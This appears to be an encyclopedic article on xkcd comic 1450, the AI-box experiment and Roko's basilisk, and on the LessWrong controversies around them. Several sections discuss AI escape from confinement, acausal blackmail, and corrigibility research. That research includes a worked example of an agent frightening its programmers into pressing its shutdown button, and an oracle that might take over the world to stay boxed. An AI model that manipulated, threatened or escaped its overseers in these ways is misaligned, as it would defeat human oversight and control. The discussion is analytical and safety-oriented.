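# xkcd 1450, "AI-Box Experiment", and the Roko's basilisk joke

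## The AI box and Roko's basilisk before the comic, 2002 to August 2014

Randall Munroe published "AI-Box Experiment", number 1450 of xkcd, his webcomic about science and computing, on 21 November 2014. In the drawing, someone opens the box that holds a superintelligent AI, and the AI demands to go back inside. The title text, which appears when a reader holds the cursor over the comic, makes fun of people who worry about Roko's basilisk. Both jokes assume some knowledge of a role-playing game from 2002 and a forum post from 2010, which came out of the circle around the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

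### The AI-box experiment

An AI box is an isolated computer that holds an AI and lets it do nothing except talk to people. Whenever people worry about an AI much cleverer than its makers, someone proposes keeping it in such a box, talking to it through a text terminal, and releasing it only when everyone is sure it is safe. On his own website in 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the stock reply that the human at the terminal is the weak point. An AI that thinks faster and better than any human would not need to defeat the hardware, because it could persuade its keeper to release it. The people he argued with answered that they could simply keep saying no.

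Nobody had a superintelligence to test this on, so Yudkowsky proposed the AI-box experiment, in which one person plays the boxed AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who alone can release it. They talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper has not let the AI out by the end, the AI player pays the gatekeeper a small sum. Gatekeepers may decide beforehand, as firmly as they like, not to release the AI. Because a human is a far weaker persuader than a superintelligence, a win by the AI player is evidence against people's belief that they could always refuse, while a loss shows little about what a superintelligence could do.

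The first two games had few rules beyond a promise of secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky then wrote a full protocol, and most of its rules keep the game close to the claim in dispute. The AI player may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. Only a voluntary release counts, so a gatekeeper who is tricked into typing the words of release has not lost. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time runs out but may resist by arguing logically or illogically, refusing outright or dropping out of character. The gatekeeper may not stall by setting tasks that no player could carry out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply claim to provide one, and the game continues as though the cure worked. The gatekeeper has the final say in any dispute about the rules.

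Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean that July, with $20 at stake. Both let him out. He later wrote that he had played three more games, against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could get out. He won the first and lost the next two, which makes three wins in five games by his own account. He stopped because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose. In 2002 his policy had been to play only people who seriously proposed boxing a superintelligence and could not imagine how it might persuade them to let it out, but he thought the later opponents were just curious.

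Neither player may ever reveal anything except the result, unless both agree. Yudkowsky said the rule spares the players embarrassment and stops sceptics from reading the transcript, finding the argument that worked, and deciding that it would never have worked on them.

The secrecy means that outsiders cannot judge how Yudkowsky won. Posters on Something Awful, a humour forum, wondered whether he had faked the games or was some kind of evil genius, and he quoted them with evident pleasure. The cryptographer Hal Finney suggested that third parties question the gatekeeper in public before a game, so that readers could see how firm the refusal was at the start. This would have helped a little. Yudkowsky himself rightly called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", since they came from five games with one persuader, self-selected opponents and no transcripts. If the players are telling the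 truth, the games refute the claim that no human could ever persuade a determined gatekeeper to let an AI out, but they don't show how often a real AI would succeed. A real gatekeeper would also have far more than $20 to lose by giving way, and perhaps far more to gain.

### Roko's argument

The basilisk grew out of a different part of Yudkowsky's work. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a forum for essays and argument about rational thinking. Many of its regulars also followed his research organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which hoped to bring about a "Friendly" AI, a superintelligence that would preserve human values. Yudkowsky had proposed early on that this AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, a goal he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). By 2010 he had called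 the proposal obsolete. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a sceptics' wiki critical of LessWrong, says people were still discussing it as a live plan that year.

On 23 July 2010, a prolific LessWrong contributor using the name Roko posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The day before, he had written about people who felt they ought to give everything they had to preventing human extinction but also had partners to consider. The new post connected this problem to timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's theory of rational choice.

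The prisoner's dilemma is the easiest way into TDT. Two players choose, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or to defect.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $10 each | You get nothing, the other gets $15 |
| **You defect** | You get $15, the other gets nothing | $1 each |

If the other player cooperates, you get $15 by defecting and $10 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting pays more in both cases, so it is the right choice under causal decision theory, the standard academic account, which judges a choice only by what it causes. But if both players defect, they get $1 each, when they could have had $10 each by cooperating.

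If the other player is an exact copy of you, it will do whatever you do, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and cooperation is plainly better. Causal decision theory still recommends defection, because your choice does not cause the copy's choice. An agent that follows TDT cooperates, because it takes account of other agents whose decisions are correlated with its own. The copy need not be perfect. If *p* is the probability that the other player's reasoning leads to the same choice as yours, cooperation is worth 10*p* dollars on average and defection is worth 15 − 14*p*, so cooperation is better when *p* is above 5/8.

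Each player must have good grounds for thinking that the other reasons in the same way, and that the other knows this too. The players do not have to meet, exchange messages or even live at the same time.

Before Yudkowsky, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had described cooperation of this kind, which he called superrationality. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on decision theory, has since applied the idea to civilisations in other parts of the multiverse. TDT was also unfinished. As *Roko's basilisk* points out, Yudkowsky's 120-page paper on it put off the formal statement of the theory.

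Roko noticed that the same reasoning seemed to allow threats. For example, suppose Alice lives now and Bob is an AI that will exist later. Bob is programmed to do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Bob cannot send Alice a message, but he does not need to, because she knows his program exactly and therefore knows what he will do. If she is certain that he will exist, she seems to have a reason to pay.

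If Bob followed causal decision theory, the threat would be empty. By the time he exists, Alice has either paid or not, so punishing her changes nothing, and Alice, who can read his program, would see that he would not do it. A Bob who follows TDT may reason differently. Alice has in effect run a copy of him in her head, so his decision and her prediction of it are correlated, much as the choices of two copies are. If he is the sort of agent that punishes non-payment, she will have foreseen it and paid. This is acausal blackmail, a threat that works only because the victim predicts the blackmailer's behaviour, without any contact between them.

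Roko then put a benevolent superintelligence in Bob's place. People die every day whom such an AI could have saved, so an AI with CEV as its goal would have a motive to press people in its past to build it sooner. It might, Roko wrote, have "precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about the risk of human extinction and gave less than all their disposable income. The threat could work only on people able to foresee it, so the punishment would fall on those who had understood the problem and helped too little, while indifferent people would enjoy the good future. Roko thought that giving more out of fear would not protect you either, because it made you a better target. He called this unjust and "oh-so-very utilitarian".

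The people in question might be long dead by the time the AI existed, but *Roko's basilisk* explains that the AI could still punish simulations of them. It adds that this would trouble only a reader who regarded an accurate copy of himself as himself. Yudkowsky had defended that view of identity on LessWrong, and most of the people the argument frightened seem to have shared it.

The "Quantum Billionaire Trick" of the title was Roko's proposed solution for worried donors. It relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, another view that Yudkowsky had defended on the site, which holds that everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality. Someone who bought a lottery ticket and firmly resolved to give any winnings to AI research would win in some branch and make an enormous donation there, meeting their obligation for the price of a ticket. A commenter asked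 Roko whether he was really doing this, and he answered "sure".

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI with CEV as its goal. In the comments, he proposed replacing CEV with something that "can't use negative incentives" on people trying to reduce the risk of extinction. Another commenter remarked that threats of torture would bring a mob to the institute's gates sooner than they would bring donations. Roko agreed and sided with the mob.

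Later accounts often reverse this and describe Roko as raising money for the AI. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* opens by comparing the argument to Pascal's wager, as though it gave people a reason to donate, but later quotes his proposal to drop CEV. The mistake is easy to make because Roko spent part of the post on how donors could avoid punishment.

### Why the threat does not work

Most of the LessWrong users who replied to Roko rejected his argument. Yudkowsky gave his own objections in August 2014 on r/Futurology, a Reddit forum about the future.

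Yudkowsky began with the obvious objection, that punishment gains the AI nothing. Once the AI exists, people in the past have already helped or failed to help, and torturing them uses resources without changing what they did. Under causal decision theory, this objection is decisive. But he also considered TDT and similar theories, which put this reasoning in question. If an agent can have good reason to cooperate with someone its choice cannot affect, perhaps it can also have good reason to carry out a threat against someone whose behaviour is already fixed. He granted that most challenges to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma also implicitly challenge this objection.

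His other objection, which does not depend on which decision theory is right, is that nobody knows enough about the AI to be blackmailed by it. Two agents who both want to cooperate without contact already need to know a great deal about each other, and a blackmailer's victim would need to know even more. The best result for the blackmailer is that the victim believes the threat and gives in, and the blackmailer then never bothers to punish those who refused. To take the threat seriously, the victim must know the AI well enough to rule this out. Alice has that knowledge in the story because she has Bob's program, but nobody has the program of a superintelligence that does not yet exist. Yudkowsky wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they were trying to. He had made the same point on 20 July in a comment on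 the economics blog Marginal Revolution, which *Roko's basilisk* reproduces. He wrote there that you would need fairly detailed knowledge of Cthulhu, H. P. Lovecraft's monster, before Cthulhu began to eat your soul.

This looks like the stronger of his objections, though it leaves the theoretical question open. An agent committed to never giving in to blackmail gives blackmailers no reason to threaten it. Yudkowsky had recommended that policy as early as 2010, when he also pointed out that a rival AI was just as easy to imagine. But nobody had proved whether an agent following TDT would refuse or give in.

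Yudkowsky wrote his explanation with some reluctance. He kept other objections to himself in case somebody found a way to repair the argument.

### The deletion and the ban

His first response, in July 2010, had been much less measured. He called Roko an idiot and wrote much of the comment in capitals. He told Roko not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because only such thinking could give them a motive to go through with it. He said the obvious course was to accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. He said he was banning the post to spare people nightmares, which Roko had mentioned someone at the Singularity Institute was already having, and to avoid giving "distant superintelligences a motive" to carry out their threats. He also doubted that anyone foolish enough to try this knew enough to bring it about, and was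 not sure he knew enough himself.

According to *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion under it within four hours. In his notice, he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", a sentence that also appears in *Redux*, a blog article about the affair on The Last Word on Nothing. He wrote that this would be reason enough to remove the post even if everything in it turned out to be false, "which is hopefully the case", and that he would delete any further comments on the subject. The ban lasted until 2015.

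Yudkowsky did not write in either message that an AI with CEV as its goal would torture anyone, but he also did not write that Roko was wrong about CEV. He had in mind blackmail by distant superintelligences, and he expected a Friendly AI to cancel out their threats. But he wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more reason to do "extremely evil things", and he mentioned how clever one had to be to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought". A reader in 2010 could fairly conclude that he took some version of the danger seriously.

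Years later, Yudkowsky explained on Reddit that Roko's scenario had struck him as obviously wrong. He had worried that somebody might find a similar idea that worked, and he saw no benefit to anyone in reading about any idea of this kind. He had treated the post as a possible information hazard, meaning information that can harm the people who learn it or others. He was indignant because Roko believed the idea was dangerous and had posted it publicly anyway. Yudkowsky admitted that shouting had been foolish and that he should have made it clear he was not agreeing with Roko.

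He gave this account of his own motives after the affair had embarrassed him, so it deserves some caution. It fits much of what he wrote at the time. The 2010 messages already mention the nightmares, the doubt that anyone knew enough, and the hope that none of it was true. But his certainty that Roko's scenario was wrong appears only in the later account.

### RationalWiki and Slate

The moderators removed the refutations along with the argument, so people who were already frightened had fewer places to learn why they need not be. Roko deleted everything else he had written on the site and left. He came back briefly that December and wrote that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas". Another user protested the censorship by threatening to make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely every time a moderator deleted a post.

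For some months people called Roko's post "the Forbidden Post". A commenter on the original thread had compared the idea to the "basilisk" in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", an image that destroys the mind of anyone who looks at it. Early in 2011, a user called cousin_it combined the names as "Roko's basilisk".

RationalWiki's account began a few months after the deletion, when an anonymous editor added a passage to the wiki's article on LessWrong about an idea supposedly so horrible that Yudkowsky had to censor it for everyone's sanity. "Yes they really do believe that," the editor wrote. The editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments, and LessWrong users could not easily correct it while their own forum banned the subject. The passage later grew into a separate article. *Roko's basilisk* explains that distressed LessWrong readers had started to email RationalWiki's editors for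 help, since it was almost the only site that discussed the idea, and includes a long section to reassure such readers.

For several years RationalWiki's account was the main public one, and scholars also relied on it. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler cites RationalWiki's copy of Roko's post because LessWrong had deleted the original.

The article *Roko's basilisk* is useful for dates and for the wording of texts that no longer exist on LessWrong, but it is much less reliable on what LessWrong users believed. It says that commenters found Roko's reasoning so compelling that they expected punishment for having read it, but also that the comments under his post contained extensive refutations. Gwern, a long-standing LessWrong user, reckoned that only a few members took the basilisk very seriously. Some people were frightened, but nobody had a good count of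 them, and the ban made counting them harder.

Two and a half years after the post, Yudkowsky opened a Reddit thread for uncensored discussion. *Roko's basilisk* reports that in the thread he kept insisting his critics were wrong, would not explain why, and tried to rename the idea "the Babyfucker".

In the summer of 2014 the story reached larger sites. On 15 June a member of MetaFilter, a community weblog, posted it under the heading *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014). The text, which matches RationalWiki's almost word for word, says that people had suffered serious distress and that some were trying to work out how to erase the evidence of themselves so that no future AI could copy and torture them. The post improved on earlier versions of the story by mentioning that Yudkowsky thought the basilisk would not work and that he refused to explain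 why.

The online magazine Slate followed on 17 July, four months before the comic, with David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach was fairly careful in describing Yudkowsky's motive. He wrote that Yudkowsky censored the basilisk because he thought the idea itself was dangerous, and that Yudkowsky did not believe such an AI existed or ever would. This is close to what Yudkowsky had written in 2010.

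Auerbach wrote that at least some LessWrong members accepted all the basilisk's premises, which made it "quite literally forbidden knowledge" for them, but his only evidence was the moderation itself. He also repeated a friend's remark that belief in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism", and LessWrong users were still objecting to that line in 2015.

Yudkowsky commented on Marginal Revolution and r/Futurology in the three weeks after Slate's article, but this did little to change where people first looked for information about the basilisk. In *Todays xkcd*, the LessWrong thread about Munroe's comic, one commenter suggested that the site finally publish a page on what its members actually thought of the basilisk, though RationalWiki's page seemed to be "pretty solidly on top of google search".

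## The comic of 21 November 2014 and its two jokes

### The eight panels

In xkcd's *AI-Box Experiment* (2014), two of the comic's regular stick figures, Cueball and Black Hat, stand next to a laptop connected by a cable to a small box. Cueball has no distinguishing features and usually plays an ordinary, sensible person. Black Hat wears a hat and makes trouble for fun. The box is labeled as holding a superintelligent AI, with a warning not to open it.

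Black Hat asks what is in the box. Cueball answers that it is the AI-box experiment and explains that a superintelligent AI "can convince anyone of anything", so if it can talk to people, it will always persuade them to let it out. Black Hat says, "Cool. Let's open it." He picks up the box, pulling it off its cable, and shakes it with the lid off while Cueball shouts at him to wait. A small glowing star floats out. It tells them in lower-case letters that it liked the box and wants to go back. Black Hat refuses. The star then fills the panel with light and repeats the demand in enormous capitals. Cueball covers his face, Black Hat yells that he agrees, and the star flies back into the box. In the last panel, they both look at the closed box in silence.

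In his explanation, Cueball claims more than Yudkowsky had shown, since Yudkowsky lost two of his five games. Cueball also talks as though the experiment involved a real AI.

Munroe reverses both roles in Yudkowsky's game. Black Hat, as gatekeeper, opens the box before the AI has said a word, and the AI wants to be inside. Whether or not Munroe intended the point, the comic illustrates that a box can fail without any argument from the AI if someone careless or malicious can open it.

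The AI gets its way by frightening Black Hat. The comic's entry on the fan wiki explain xkcd, *1450*, first says the AI convinced even Black Hat, then allows that it may simply have threatened him. On the day the comic came out, one reader commented there that this was coercion, not persuasion. Another replied that Munroe could hardly write a superintelligent argument, so he used special effects to stand for one. The first reader seems to be right. The AI's plain request fails, it never gives a reason, and Black Hat gives in when the light goes off in his face. By then the AI is also outside the box and can do more than talk, so the scene has no bearing on whether a boxed AI could argue its way out.

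### Whether an AI that likes its box would be safe

Readers of explain xkcd suggested several reasons why the AI might want to stay in its box: to protect people from itself, to protect itself from people, or because all the cats on the internet had taught it to love boxes. One reader thought of the "useless box", a toy that does nothing except switch itself off when someone switches it on.

Researchers have seriously considered building AIs with preferences a little like these. An oracle AI is designed only to answer questions and to stay confined. explain xkcd refers readers to *Thinking inside the box*, a paper on how to control such an AI, and says that it may be very hard to specify a goal that would lead an AI to do good in the world at large, but that it might be easier to specify that the AI should stay in its box and answer questions. If so, people could build a safe oracle sooner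 than a safe AI that acts freely. An AI with this goal would have no reason to talk its way out.

In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, the LessWrong thread about the comic, a user remarked that an AI whose goal was to stay in a box might still want to take over the universe. Yudkowsky agreed and wrote that an oracle which would "manipulate outside events" so that it never had to leave was "not a very good Oracle design". Such an oracle would have reason to set up a second AI outside to keep it in. The user philh suggested a sequel in which the AI comes out again for ten minutes and arranges the end of all life on Earth, so that nobody can ever reopen the box. TobyBartels thought that the AI's outing in the comic was already that intervention.

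The objection depends on what the AI wants. The box is only a means of limiting an AI's influence on the world. If the AI's goal is to be in the box for as long as possible, everyone who might lift the lid is an obstacle, and the AI has a reason to gain power over them. An AI that wanted to affect the world only through its answers would not have this reason, but that goal is harder to define.

Yudkowsky had recently worked on a very similar problem. On 18 October, MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a report he had co-written about AI systems that accept correction from their makers. *Corrigibility* considers an agent that pursues its ordinary goal until somebody presses a shutdown button, and then gets a fixed payoff for shutting down. If the payoff is too low, the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, and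 if it is too high, the agent has a reason to make them press it.

For example, suppose the agent's ordinary work is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will. If the agent frightened its programmers instead, its work would be worth only 8, but the chance of a press would rise to 90%. If *c* is the payoff for shutting down, working normally is worth 9 + 0.1*c* on average and frightening the programmers is worth 0.8 + 0.9*c*. The agent does better by frightening them whenever *c* is above 10.25.

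Soares and colleagues warned that such an agent might do deliberate harm to get its button pressed. The AI in the comic does much the same to Black Hat, though it wants to be boxed rather than switched off. There is no sign that Munroe knew the paper. Soares and colleagues could remove the problem in their simple model by setting *c* to the most the agent could get from its ordinary work, which is 10 in the example. But they knew of no solution that met all their requirements, including that any new agents the AI built should obey the button too.

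In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) are more optimistic. They propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, and they think the danger of manipulation is manageable. They imagine an AI that is supposed to make cute pictures of animals but makes disturbing ones so that people will switch it off. Its makers could then build a new version that would be shut down sooner for doing the work than for misbehaving. They add that once an AI has shut down, it can't keep taking precautions to make sure it has succeeded. This second point doesn't apply to the AI in the comic, which is presumably still running inside its box and could still take precautions against someone opening the lid. Goldstein and Robinson also note that an AI seeking only a temporary shutdown might set up defences before shutting down.

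In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) also considers making shutdown an AI's main goal, as a failsafe in case the AI is more capable than its makers expected. Conitzer concedes that the AI might first make large changes to the world to ensure that it gets shut down. To prevent this, Conitzer proposes putting a quick, simple off switch behind a deliberately weak barrier, so that any dangerously capable AI could reach the switch at once and would not need to do anything else.

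*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes two designs that don't depend on the oracle liking its box. In one, the oracle shuts down before anyone reads its answer, so it gains nothing by trying to influence the reader. In the other, it can only choose from a limited list of answers that its makers know or strongly suspect to be safe. These designs address the problem Yudkowsky raised more directly, because they aim to remove the oracle's motive for manipulating people.

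His reply assumes that the AI cares about staying boxed far into the future and plans against remote risks to that goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the shutdown problem needs substantial further assumptions and evidence before it can support fears of human extinction, and the same caution seems right here. An AI with a mild, short-sighted preference for its box might be harmless, but Yudkowsky was right that wanting to stay in the box is not enough to make an AI safe.

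### The title text and rival threats

In the title text, the speaker is working on a superintelligent AI "that will eternally torment everyone who failed to make fun of ...". Munroe keeps the AI and the punishment from Roko's argument but changes the demand from helping create the AI to mocking those people. This demand is very easy to meet, and anyone who passes the joke on has probably met it.

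The joke resembles a reply to Pascal's wager. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is prudent even without good evidence, because the possible reward is infinite. Diderot and Voltaire objected in the next century that there is more than one god to bet on. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, writes that most people probably consider this objection decisive, though he disputes its more ambitious version. Applied to the basilisk, the objection is that anyone can imagine another AI with a different demand, so there is no reason to obey Roko's AI in particular.

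Munroe's AI does not support this objection. The following example, with made-up numbers, illustrates why. Suppose that Roko's AI and Munroe's AI each have a one-in-a-million chance of existing, and that each would inflict a punishment of 10 million units. Ignoring either threat then gives you an expected loss of 10 units. Suppose also that you lose 3 units by helping Roko's AI and nothing by mocking. Your expected losses are as follows.

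| | You mock | You do not mock |
|---|---|---|
| **You help** | 3 | 13 |
| **You do not help** | 10 | 20 |

The best choice is to help and mock, which leaves you with a loss of 3 units. Mocking leaves you 10 units better off whether or not you help, and helping leaves you 7 units better off whether or not you mock. The two threats don't cancel, because you can satisfy both AIs at once. You can give money to Roko's AI while laughing at people who fear it, though that would be odd.

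The second AI weakens Roko's threat only if its demand conflicts with that of Roko's AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions a god like this, Martin's "perverse master", who punishes people for betting on him and rewards those who don't. If we replace Munroe's AI with one that punishes everyone who helped Roko's, your expected loss from helping is 13 units, because you give 3 and can expect to lose 10 to the second AI. Your expected loss from not helping is 10, so the first threat no longer gives you a reason to help.

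With these numbers, helping is the worse choice only if the chance of the second AI is more than seven in ten million. If the chance is only one in ten million, the expected loss is 4 for helping and still 10 for not helping, so Roko's threat is again a reason to help.

LessWrong users disagreed about this. In the thread about the comic, AmagicalFishy asked why anyone should take the basilisk more seriously than countless other imaginable AIs, such as one that rewards everyone who did not help create it. RowanE answered that any future AI will be built by people, so we know something about what it will be like and cannot assume that every possible AI has an equally likely opposite. The same argument came up in another LessWrong discussion, *many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*. One participant pointed out that people build AIs to do useful things, which rules out nearly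 all possible minds. The other replied that an AI might still punish the followers of Roko's basilisk because it wanted to enslave humanity itself. The first granted that the conclusion might still be right.

RowanE is right that the probabilities need not be equal, but this does not show that Roko's AI is more likely than one that punishes its helpers. Nobody has a serious estimate of either probability. Yudkowsky's main objection is that nobody knows enough about any such AI to be blackmailed by it. This is stronger than the objection that rival threats cancel out, because it does not require the threats to balance.

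Munroe also leaves out the decision theory. Roko's victim has to work out the threat from the AI's own reasoning, but the speaker in the title text announces what his AI will do and is building it to do that. This is an ordinary threat from a person, which you could take seriously without having heard of TDT. DanArmak, another user in the thread about the comic, wondered whether the basilisk needed acausal reasoning either. If people were building an AI to punish everyone who had not helped, you might join them because you feared they would succeed without you. DanArmak saw no strong reason to think that anybody would build one.

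The title text works as a parody because it has the same form as Roko's argument. If a merely possible AI can oblige you to give away your money, another can oblige you to make jokes, and the same is true of any other demand someone might invent. This is a good reason to distrust the argument, but it does not show which step is wrong.

explain xkcd gives two readings of the line. In the first, Munroe thinks that mocking the basilisk is a better use of people's time than building it, and he invents an identical basilisk aimed at the opposite side. The wiki describes the result as "mutually assured destruction". This does not quite fit the wording. Munroe's AI punishes people who failed to mock, and somebody who both feared the basilisk and made fun of it would be safe.

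In the second reading, Munroe believed that some people really were proposing to build Roko's AI. explain xkcd calls this belief "a somewhat infamous misconception" and traces it to a wiki article that wrongly suggested Yudkowsky was demanding money for the project. An editor has marked that explanation as needing a citation. The belief is wrong about Roko, who opposed building such an AI. The phrase "the Roko's Basilisk people" could refer to people who feared the basilisk or to its supposed builders, so it is unclear from the title text alone whether Munroe shared the mistake.

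## Yudkowsky's Reddit reply and the dispute over it, November 2014 to October 2015

### The reply on r/xkcd

Yudkowsky answered the comic on r/xkcd, the Reddit forum for xkcd's readers, with a reply criticizing RationalWiki. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, the user Alexander Wales called it a "twelve paragraph comment about RationalWiki" and pointed out that nobody had brought RationalWiki up. Another user, Artaxerxes, complained of its "finger pointing" and "serious business tone". A third, XiXiDu, quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky accused RationalWiki of a false statement about TDT that seemed "either malicious or willfully ignorant". Yudkowsky called this the first false statement, so he presumably went on to describe others.

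This reply is easy to confuse with Yudkowsky's comments on r/Futurology that August, which explained why the basilisk does not work. LessWrong users were sharing links to both. One user, FiftyTwo, who had just discovered the August explanation, liked it enough to suggest reposting it on LessWrong with less sarcasm. Another asked about "one of Eliezer's replies" and quoted a passage from the August comments.

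A moderator of r/xkcd removed the November reply under the forum's third rule, "Be nice", which forbids deliberately inflammatory or antagonistic posts. The moderator wrote that the comic had not mentioned RationalWiki and that Yudkowsky had no reason to bring his "personal vendetta" against it there. Most of the comments under the reply were also removed for breaking the same rule. The LessWrong user who reported the removals also told people where to find a copy. According to the user TobyBartels, an edited version of the reply was later restored, along with much of the discussion.

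### TDT and simulated copies

RationalWiki had written that, under timeless decision theory (TDT), punishing a copy or simulation of you counts as punishing you. Yudkowsky answered that TDT is "completely agnostic" about such questions. The theory covers how to choose, but not who you are or what you should care about.

Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, helps to explain why he was right about this. Omega, a being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly, offers you two boxes. The transparent one contains $1,000, and the opaque one contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one, and Omega has put the million in only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind.

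Suppose Omega makes its prediction by running a simulation of you. Under TDT, you should take only the opaque box. You and the simulation reason the same way and will reach the same answer, so you can expect $1 million if you take one box and $1,000 if you take both. You would still take one box for the money even if you thought of the simulation as a stranger or as a program that feels nothing.

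Now suppose an AI will torture a simulation of you unless you pay it $1,000. TDT may tell you that your decision is correlated with the AI's, but it can't tell you how bad the torture would be for you. If you regard the simulation as yourself, it would be terrible. If you regard it as somebody else and care only about yourself, it would cost you nothing, and you would keep your $1,000. Someone who follows causal decision theory can hold either view of the simulation as well. (Roko did not use the separate argument that you might already be the simulation.)

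Alexander Kruel, a blogger who had criticised LessWrong and MIRI for years, defended RationalWiki under the username XiXiDu. He wrote that calling its statement malicious was "a huge exaggeration", and as evidence he quoted the entry on TDT in LessWrong's own wiki and a passage by Roko. A user called Document replied that the quotation and XiXiDu's claim about it had nothing in common except that both involved simulations, and that Roko's next words showed XiXiDu had misread him. Another user, Kyre, also complained of selective quotation, but had mistaken Roko's words for Yudkowsky's and was corrected.

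TobyBartels thought that Roko had described this way of reasoning without recommending it, and that RationalWiki's editors might have misunderstood him. In that case their statement was wrong but not clearly malicious. This seems the fairest verdict, because Yudkowsky had defended both TDT and this view of copies on the same website, and an outsider could easily confuse the two.

By March 2021, RationalWiki's editors had given the view about copies its own heading in *Roko's basilisk*, separate from TDT, and had traced the view to 1990s discussions on the Extropians mailing list, which Yudkowsky frequented.

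### The quarrel over tone

On LessWrong, people argued much more about Yudkowsky's manner than about TDT. The user thakil thought Yudkowsky might well be right to be angry but that his anger looked bad, and drafted a short, cheerful apology for him to use instead. In the draft, Yudkowsky admits he overreacted, adds that everyone else overreacted to his overreaction, and invites people to read the more sensible things he has written since.

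thakil had practical reasons for this. Many people had never heard the accusations that Yudkowsky was answering, so he was publicising them. A long justification also makes the person giving it look less sorry. And in a public argument, as in a formal debate, the people you need to convince are the audience, so it does little good to defeat your opponent point by point.

Yudkowsky had also posted on xkcd's forum, where the LessWrong user IlyaShpitser thought he was "Still failing to do it right". IlyaShpitser wanted the people involved to agree on a simple message and keep repeating it. The message would be that the original response was an overreaction, that removing material that makes some people anxious is reasonable, and that the thought experiment has a serious area of decision theory behind it, just as Schrödinger's cat has quantum mechanics behind it. IlyaShpitser advised against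 mentioning "Newcomb-like problems", which almost nobody would understand. Vaniver, another LessWrong user, liked this enough to post it on xkcd's forum.

Somebody else suggested that MIRI raise money by selling plush basilisks. Whenever anyone said that LessWrong was terrified of the basilisk, its users could agree and offer to sell them one. ThisSpaceAvailable thought it would be more appropriate to give a plush basilisk to everyone who did not donate.

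Richard_Kennaway criticised thakil's "vapid temporising" and wrote that sometimes you have to stand up and tell people the facts, "and damn the consequences". Another user remarked that this was an odd thing to say on a site known for its utilitarianism. Richard_Kennaway replied that he had been exaggerating, and meant that setting out the facts clearly mattered most and that worrying about reputation would do harm. FiftyTwo answered that if Yudkowsky's manner made fewer people take him seriously, fewer people would learn the facts.

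Brillyant doubted that any approach could work. If Yudkowsky said nothing, people would think he was hiding something, and if he replied, he would give his critics what they wanted. A joke would make him look unrepentant, and a solemn answer would make him look as though he was taking it too seriously. Wales replied that Yudkowsky could still limit the damage by not engaging, since engaging led to mockery on forums such as r/SubredditDrama, where Reddit users follow other people's arguments.

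Wales and thakil had the stronger case, at least about the r/xkcd reply. A moderator had deleted the reply for its hostility, and it gave xkcd readers who had never heard of RationalWiki's article a reason to look the article up. But Kennaway had a point, because RationalWiki had made mistakes that a joke would not correct.

The user V_V wrote that RationalWiki might have misrepresented the basilisk, but that Yudkowsky had no right to object when people learned about it there, since he had censored the subject on LessWrong for years. ThisSpaceAvailable answered that you can help to cause a problem and still be entitled to complain about it. V_V was right that Yudkowsky shared the blame for sending people to RationalWiki, but the ban does not excuse the mistake about TDT. LessWrong users were free to discuss TDT, and the site's wiki had an entry on it, which XiXiDu had just quoted.

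Yudkowsky took part in the thread, and some of his comments made the dispute worse. One user complained that several members of LessWrong's Facebook group had lost access without warning a few months earlier, and that some of them had taken part in threads about Slate's article. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had banned them. He said he had learned that the group was giving people a terrible impression of LessWrong, so he had removed everyone who he thought had made stupid comments. He wrote that people mocking the basilisk were only some of those he removed, but that they were "a perfectly legitimate target". Another user told him that banning people without explanation is a good way to make enemies. One of the banned members thanked him for finally clearing up the mystery and asked what the stupid comment had been.

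### Roko's basilisk or every basilisk

LessWrong users also disagreed about how much Yudkowsky had denied. Jiro thought better public relations would achieve nothing unless Yudkowsky allowed free discussion and denied that "the basilisk or anything like it" could put anyone in danger. AlexMennen replied that Yudkowsky had made that denial many times. Jiro thought Yudkowsky had denied only the version that was causing trouble and still accepted the basilisk in principle.

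RationalWiki's article includes statements by Yudkowsky that are relevant to both positions. In a Reddit comment, he put the probability that a Friendly AI would torture people for not helping to create it at about zero, and wrote that rational agents ignore blackmail. TobyBartels remembered reading the figure somewhere around the discussion of the comic, but this doesn't establish that it appeared in the r/xkcd reply. The article also reports that Yudkowsky did not consider it provably safe to openly discuss acausal trade with superintelligences, and in August he had withheld some of his objections in case somebody found a way around them.

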